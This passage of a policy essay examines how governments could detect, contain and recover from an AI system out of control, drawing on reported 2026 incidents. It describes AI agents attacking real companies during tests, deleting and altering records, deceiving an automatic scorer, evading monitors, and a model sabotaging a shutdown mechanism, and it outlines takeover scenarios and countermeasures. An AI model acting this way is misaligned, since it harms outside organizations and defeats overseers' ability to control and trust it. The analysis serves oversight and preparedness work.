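Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected. In the worst case, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then entered a security company's database. In another, a model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. The earliest case happened in January 2026,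 but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models discounted strong evidence that the targets were real. The company had detailed records of its own models, but it was hurrying to disclose the incidents and got its first account partly wrong. A government trying to identify an attacker in the first days of a crisis would have less information.

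Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, was examining it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### How far this was from losing control

None of the published accounts describes loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, but they ran on computers that OpenAI had assigned to them, and their activity died down by the end of July 13, after many of their runs had ended. METR could not tell why so many ended at once, but it was not because anyone had noticed the attack, since OpenAI did not yet know about it.

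The July attack comes closer to counting as loss of control under RAND's broader definition, which depends on whether human oversight failed to constrain a system. Oversight plainly failed, though the consequences were far from catastrophic.

Anthropic's incidents were further from loss of control. In each run a single model worked alone, and Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight. One model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic has an interest in judging its own models leniently, but it released the full record of the worst case and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

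### The disagreement over likelihood

One of METR's investigators, speaking for herself, thinks the July attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved one agent working alone. She expects leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could end up running it. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

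Other experts think such fears are overdone. The House of Lords Library's briefing cites a 2023 article that says so, and it reported in January 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. The summer's incidents give the skeptics some support, because all of them happened in tests, usually after someone made a mistake with the computers.

Both sides can also cite the agents' behavior in July, when they tried to deceive an automatic scorer but made little effort to hide from people. A skeptic can take this as a sign that the agents only wanted to pass a test. The investigator takes it as a reason to worry that the next group of agents might hide from people, and do it well.

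A common objection to takeover scenarios is that AI systems need computers and electricity, which people can cut off. The investigator's scenario partly answers this objection, because a company that had not noticed the agents would keep supplying both. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether companies would notice them.

The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring failed in July, and the company says it has since improved the system. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior, but another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Newer Claude models also behaved better. In a simulated version of the worst case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of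 the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is still a high rate for an attack on an outside company.

The incidents are strong evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes without anyone noticing, but much weaker evidence that agents could take over a company, let alone a country. On the British scale, an event's score rises by a full point only if new evidence makes the event about ten times more likely. An official could reasonably decide that the evidence from 2026 does not make the extreme scenario that much more likely. But that official could no longer use a break-in like July's as the reasonable worst case, because it has already happened.

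### What governments have in place

A plan sets out who does what in a crisis. A power lets officials give binding orders, a reporting duty gets them information, and research may later improve all of these. A few arrangements that governments had by late 2026 fit none of these descriptions.

| Place | Arrangement | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Research | Running since 2023 |
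| Britain | Central AI Risk Function | Coordination | Running since 2023 |
| Britain | Capability to respond to incidents with AI agents | Not yet built | Funding announced by September 2026 |
| United States | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary review | In effect |
| United States | Export controls on AI models | Power | Used in June 2026 |
| United States | AI Kill Switch Act | Power and reporting duty | Not passed |
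| California, New York | State laws on advanced AI | Reporting duty | Signed in 2025 |
| China | National Emergency Response Plan | Plan | Released in February 2025 |
| China | Emergency guidelines for generative AI | Guidance for companies | Issued in September 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act and its Code of Practice | Reporting duty | Code published in July 2025 |

### Britain

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated the British government's preparedness for AI loss of control. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on March 5 but did not name a mechanism. He cited the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

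He could have named the Central AI Risk Function, a government unit set up in 2023 that works with the institute to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks, including loss of control. Perhaps he left it out because reducing a risk is a different job from managing a crisis. The government had also commissioned the 2025 RAND study by Somani and colleagues on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, but that was research and did not commit anyone to act. The response capability that Narayan described in September would come closer to answering the question.

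Britain's general arrangements for cyberattacks are more developed. The National Cyber Security Centre leads the defense and grades incidents by severity. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the center judged 204 of 429 incidents nationally significant in its 2025 review. If a rogue AI crisis began as an unexplained cyberattack, the center would probably be in charge at first.

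Officials might lack the authority to do much about the AI system itself. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted by Gevao in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The centre proposed giving ministers powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. TIME wrote that the proposals could also serve as a model for countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

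The think tank may have overstated its case slightly. The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency laws, which could in principle include orders to an AI company. But the government chose not to use the act even for Covid-19, and a British order might achieve little if the model were running in an American data center.

### The United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before release. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), the order also directed officials to decide which models are capable enough to qualify and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. These measures could prevent some crises, but they do not set out what officials would do once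 a system was out of control.

The government can restrict access to AI models quickly without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call noted in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But export controls limit who may obtain a model, and would not obviously stop agents running inside the developer's own data center.

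The bill that Roll Call was reporting on, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would fill that gap. Proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, it would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after a serious incident, such as an AI system unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal to the secretary would not suspend the order.

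The secretary could give an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so a well-founded fear of one would not be enough. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the July attack. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a test, and the government could reply that it stopped being a test when they attacked another company. The bill says that red-teaming happens in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". Its text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind.

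The bill had not passed by late November. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The United States seems to have no federal plan for losing control of an AI system. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on AI emergencies, says that no federal plan covers a system crossing a dangerous threshold. The organization wants such plans written, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. A secret plan might also exist. The cybersecurity agency that held the 2024 exercise published a guide in January 2025, but that guide covers voluntarily sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents.

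### China and the European Union

China has gone furthest in putting AI into a general emergency plan. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and cover every stage from prevention to recovery. The committee also adopted preventing loss of control as a principle in a separate framework.

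China's national plan lists "AI security", but officials may still not know how to respond. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe are underdeveloped. "AI security" could also cover a chatbot that spreads banned political opinions. Still, a Chinese official who wants to plan for rogue AI can cite the national plan instead of first having to prove that the subject deserves serious attention.

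The European Union has focused on AI developers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code does not tell governments what to do when they receive a report.

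### When the clock starts

The reporting deadlines vary a good deal:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| European Union | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| New York | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days |

These reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic learned of theirs late. OpenAI found the evidence on July 20, so even a 72-hour deadline would have given it until July 23, ten days after the attack had died down. Anthropic could have met a 24-hour deadline for its January incident and still reported it about seven months after it happened. The first public warning of the July attack came from the victim, Hugging Face, which did not know that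 the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

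## What a loss-of-control plan would have to contain

Even if a company reports a runaway AI system on time, officials must still decide what to do about it. Smith and colleagues reported that RAND's players wanted a detailed plan for that moment, and several researchers have proposed parts of one. Gruetzemacher's proposal closely follows an American standard for handling computer break-ins, in which defenders detect an incident, verify it, respond and recover. He divides the response into containing the system and then removing it. A government would also have to decide what triggers the plan and who may give the orders.

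### Detecting and verifying

Detection depends mostly on the companies, which test models before release and monitor them afterward. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and nobody can monitor every copy of a publicly downloadable model. Researchers have not agreed on the best warning signs.

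The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed seven warning signs, using a method intelligence agencies developed to warn of attacks. Analysts first decide which behaviors would point to a threat, then look for evidence of each. The institute's signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and drifting away from safe behavior. One of its examples of self-preservation is a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

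The institute grades the evidence from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, an emergency in which control has failed and corrections no longer work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or tests, and level 4 covers cases with features such as deliberate concealment and measurable harm. The July 2026 attack fits both levels, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test but broke into a real company and altered records of what they had done. Whether an official waited or raised the alarm would have depended on whether they judged the attack by its setting or by the agents' behavior. The institute published its scale five months before the attack. It could fix this problem by grading incidents according to where the harm occurred.

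It also describes limits of its own that are harder to fix. A dangerous system may behave in ways nobody has listed, may already be in wide use by the time the scale reaches level 4, and may act faster than people can respond.

Most alarms about rare events are false, so officials also need a way to verify them. Suppose a rogue AI had caused one of the 204 nationally significant incidents in Britain's 2025 review of cyberattacks, and officials had a test that always caught the real case but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. They would get about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have a 9 percent chance of being right. If they ran a second test with the same error rate on the flagged cases, a case flagged by both tests would have a 66 percent chance of being real.

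The two tests would need to use different evidence. Two teams that read the same altered record, such as one from the July attack, would probably make the same mistake.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that the response should still work when both work poorly. This is hard to reconcile with his prescribing different responses to hostile and accidental loss of control, since he acknowledges that he does not explain how officials would tell them apart. His definitions suggest a test. An accidental spiral should stop when engineers cut the links between the systems involved, whereas a hostile system would look for a way around the cut. Engineers could cut one link and watch the response, although a patient hostile system might deliberately not react.

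### When to act

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a numerical one. Its authors reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost, which was about $30 billion for the lowest. They also set a threshold of $1.4 billion. This is an inflation-adjusted version of the one American officials used in 2011, when they counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion.

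Stix and colleagues call an event below the line a deviation. An event above it is a bounded loss of control if people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control means an outcome such as human extinction, after which nobody would be left to carry out a plan.

Stix and colleagues drew the line to sort scenarios, and it would make a poor trigger. They used the same cost estimate to measure both how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A system that had done little damage so far might therefore count as a deviation even if engineers could not remove it, and officials would want to hear about such a system early. Stix and colleagues leave open which deviations are warnings of something worse and what officials should do about them.

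Any trigger based on harm already done will come late. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act sets its trigger at ten deaths or $100 million of damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses Chinese emergency planning, reserves "catastrophe" for larger events, which could kill at least dozens of people. Suppose a runaway system has done $1 million of damage and the total doubles every day. It would pass $100 million within a week and $1.4 billion less than four days later. Setting the trigger at $100 million instead of $1.4 billion would help only if officials could do something useful in that time.

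Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each kind of containment at roughly the damage that the containment itself would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but it makes officials wait for damage that they might have prevented. It would be better to compare the cost of acting with the damage still to come, and to act if

**p × D × q > K**

Here *p* is the probability that a rogue AI is really responsible, *D* is the further damage it would do, *q* is the share of that damage that containment would prevent, and *K* is the cost of containment. Suppose *D* is $200 billion, *q* is one half and *K* is $50 billion. After the first test in the British example, *p* is 9 percent and the expected saving is only $9 billion, so officials should wait. After the second test, *p* is 66 percent and the expected saving is $66 billion, so they should act. An equally effective measure that cost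 $5 billion would be worth taking after the first test. A plan should therefore set lower triggers for cheap measures, especially those that engineers can easily reverse.

### Who gives the order

For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically, without waiting for approval. A pause may be enough to end the problem. Against a hostile system, he wants people to decide how to respond. They would escalate in steps, with approval from a higher level for each one, and keep every step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

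He does not name the officials who could approve each step, and governments have not fully settled the question either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to carry it out.

Gruetzemacher raises the hardest case, in which the people who run the infrastructure cannot reach anyone in charge. He suggests that they may need standing orders to shut it down if they hear nothing. Such orders would prevent a rogue AI from protecting itself by cutting off communications. But if losing communications triggers a shutdown, a foreign army or a bad storm could black out a country by cutting them. It would be safer to limit standing orders to steps that engineers can undo within hours, such as disconnecting a data center from the internet.

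### Containing the system

An AI system that operates worldwide needs data centers, networks and power, and Gruetzemacher adds robots and factories. Containment means cutting off enough of these to stop the system from acting freely, even if copies of it survive. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they would disrupt:

| Class | Against a hostile system | Against accidental loss of control |
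|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Cutting networks, shutting down computing, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

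Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data center, but class 1 measures might have to cut off a large part of the country's computing, because Gruetzemacher thinks that a system that has spread further is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 1 assumes that the system depends on machines that officials can reach. If it were running on home computers and phones, closing data centers could do great harm without stopping it.

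Containment is therefore most likely to work during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable system has escaped but has not yet established itself elsewhere.

He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken or tampered-with breaker disconnects the system. That is sensible for a research model. But if an AI system runs part of a hospital or a power grid, disconnecting it could be more dangerous than leaving it connected, so planners would need to choose the default for each site.

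### Three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. It finds that none is likely to be reliable.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which the military would detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better-protected targets. Nobody can know how well the pulse would work without setting one off.

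Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses in between. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, which would hurt the AI but also everyone trying to fight it. To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might respond with their own weapons.

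Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would still disrupt banks, emergency services and industry. One of the three methods Vermeer considers is for nearly all the largest network companies to stop announcing their routes at once. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another is for the government to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the records would keep the system working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

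The third way is to disconnect the equipment. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some. All three methods would only slow or contain the AI, and engineers would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

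Vermeer's last option is to send specialized AI against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue system. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to have a chance of winning, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's main advantage is that it could have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue AI might have only stolen computing power.

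Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and anything that would need long negotiations with other countries. His results therefore show that one country acting alone and at short notice has no good way to stop a worldwide system. They apply much less to a system running in a few known places, where he thinks other measures would probably work with less damage.

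### Agreements drafted beforehand

Vermeer's options look worse because he assumed there would be no time to start negotiating with other governments. Governments could do some of that negotiating earlier. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argues for treaties negotiated before a crisis and for procedures that international organizations can use without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital and emerging technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

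Such procedures would help governments share information, but neither body can order anyone to close a data center. A treaty could require governments to close one, although many would be reluctant to give up that decision in advance. A narrower agreement would be easier to reach. It could specify whom to call, what evidence to send, and how quickly the other government must answer.

Even a limited agreement can help, as the British and American understanding about Iceland did in 1941. War Plan Red was written without a similar understanding with Canada.

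### Removing the system and recovering

A hostile system can start again if officials restore the networks before removing it. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. He would use Vermeer's specialized AI tools mainly at this stage, because they cannot cut off a system's power or connections quickly. He was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study, so the two proposals are not entirely independent. The surest method is to replace the computers and network equipment, but he doubts any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

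Officials lack a way to show that a network is clean, so they would have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose that keeping the networks shut costs $5 billion a day, that a surviving copy of the system would do another $100 billion of damage, and that each day of searching halves the chance that a copy survives. If that chance starts at 20 percent, the first day of searching prevents an expected $10 billion of damage, twice what it costs. Once the chance falls to 10 percent, another day would prevent only $5 billion, the same as its cost. Officials could then reasonably reopen the networks with a one-in-ten chance that the system would return, so the plan should explain how to shut them down again.

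Recovery has to repair the damage done by the government's response as well as by the AI. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital systems for several days could disrupt supply chains on an unprecedented scale. He notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe but that no government has acted on their work. He also thinks a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but left power concentrated in a few hands.

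Nobody has proposed an order for restoring services. Hospitals and food distributors would want their networks back first, before engineers had finished searching for copies of the AI. Planners could decide beforehand which of these services can run on separate equipment until the search is over.

### What the authors of War Plan Red had to work with

The American officers who planned for war with Britain had much better information than AI planners have.

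| | War Plan Red | A plan for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Britain | Unknown, perhaps until days into the crisis |
| Opponent's strength | Tables of ships and troops with dates of arrival | Test results that soon go out of date |
| Geography | Maps of ports, railways and canals | Some data center locations, but not where copies would go |
| Means of response | An army and a navy that took orders | Machines and networks that mostly belong to private firms |

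FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) stresses that private companies have a much larger part in developing AI than they had in developing nuclear weapons and the internet, which began as government projects. This complicates the government's response. American railroads were also private in 1930, but officials had some idea of how to take charge of them because the government had run them during the First World War, whereas few officials today have run a large data center.

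*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the American government could detect and respond to AI threats. It borrows from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates the similarity, because pandemic planners can study many past epidemics, while AI planners have only a few incidents, most of them from tests.

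But an estimate of the situation covers both sides, and AI planners could complete much of the part about their own side. Vermeer's counts of root-server operators, internet exchange points and cables are a start. Planners could add how long each data center takes to shut down and which services would stop with it. Like the details of railways and harbors in War Plan Red, these facts would be useful even if the planners were wrong about the opponent.

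### Would the effort be better spent on prevention?

Vermeer concludes that the lack of good countermeasures makes it even more important to prevent a rogue AI crisis. Someone could go further and argue that governments should spend nothing on responding to one.

Stix and colleagues give a reason to plan for loss of control as well as try to prevent it. Even if researchers learned how to give AI systems the right goals, a system could still malfunction, and nobody could prove in advance that it never would. They conclude that society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat eventually, but the probability depends heavily on the time period. If prevention had a 99 percent chance of working each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 18 percent over 20 years and 63 percent over a century. An 18 percent chance is enough to justify some planning, and part of that planning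 has to happen before prevention fails. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes this need for advance planning as a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI. RAND is paid to do such research, but the point is hard to dispute for anything that takes months to build or negotiate.

The objection is more persuasive about people than about money. Verifying that an AI system is out of control takes the same rare skills as preventing loss of control. But most of the work on containment and recovery needs electrical engineers, lawyers and hospital managers, who would not otherwise be doing AI safety research.

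### Would a general emergency plan be enough?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a country's AI strategy. A government that agreed with them might strengthen its power grid and hospitals, keep an all-hazards plan built around effects such as a long blackout, and see no need for a plan about rogue AI.

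This would cover most of the recovery stage, probably better than a specialized plan would, because officials would use the arrangements in ordinary emergencies. A good cyber plan would add much of what is needed for detection and isolating infected machines.

Neither would give officials a way to distinguish a rogue AI from a foreign attacker, which RAND's players needed to do before they could choose a response. An all-hazards plan also calls for ending a blackout as soon as possible. In a rogue AI crisis, the government might have caused the blackout on purpose, and an engineer following the plan could let the AI start again by restoring power early. The plan would need at least an exception for this case.

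### Would any plan work against a far more capable system?

Gruetzemacher says that response has been neglected partly because of a belief that a superintelligent AI would be unmanageable. Such an AI might foresee every measure in a response plan, or persuade the people in charge not to carry the plan out. He concedes part of this in his taxonomy, where he says that no response plan is needed for a crisis in which regaining control is impossible. Vermeer's results also support the belief for an AI that has already spread worldwide.

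Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outwit such a system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, a robot's hardware could shut it down unless it regularly received a coded authorization from people. Power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no one can override through a network. The system would then have to use less reliable methods, such as persuading a guard.

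*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, discusses a RAND paper that is similarly optimistic about protecting infrastructure from superintelligence. The essay points out that, if the paper were right, the defenses would stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, and so would also work against a criminal or a government that controlled one. That would be a remarkable achievement, and governments should not count on it until security researchers have tried hard to break such defenses.

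The objection also assumes that the system is far more capable than the people fighting it, which may not be true in the first serious crisis. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that are hard to remove because they are everywhere, copy themselves and adapt to avoid removal. Britain's AI minister said that good existing security would almost certainly have stopped even the July attack.

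Officials would probably not know at first whether they could still regain control. If they could not, they would lose little more by trying an ordinary response, so it makes sense to plan as if they could. This reasoning does not justify the most drastic measures. If officials set off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against a system that engineers could have removed by other means, the pulse might well be the worst part of the disaster.
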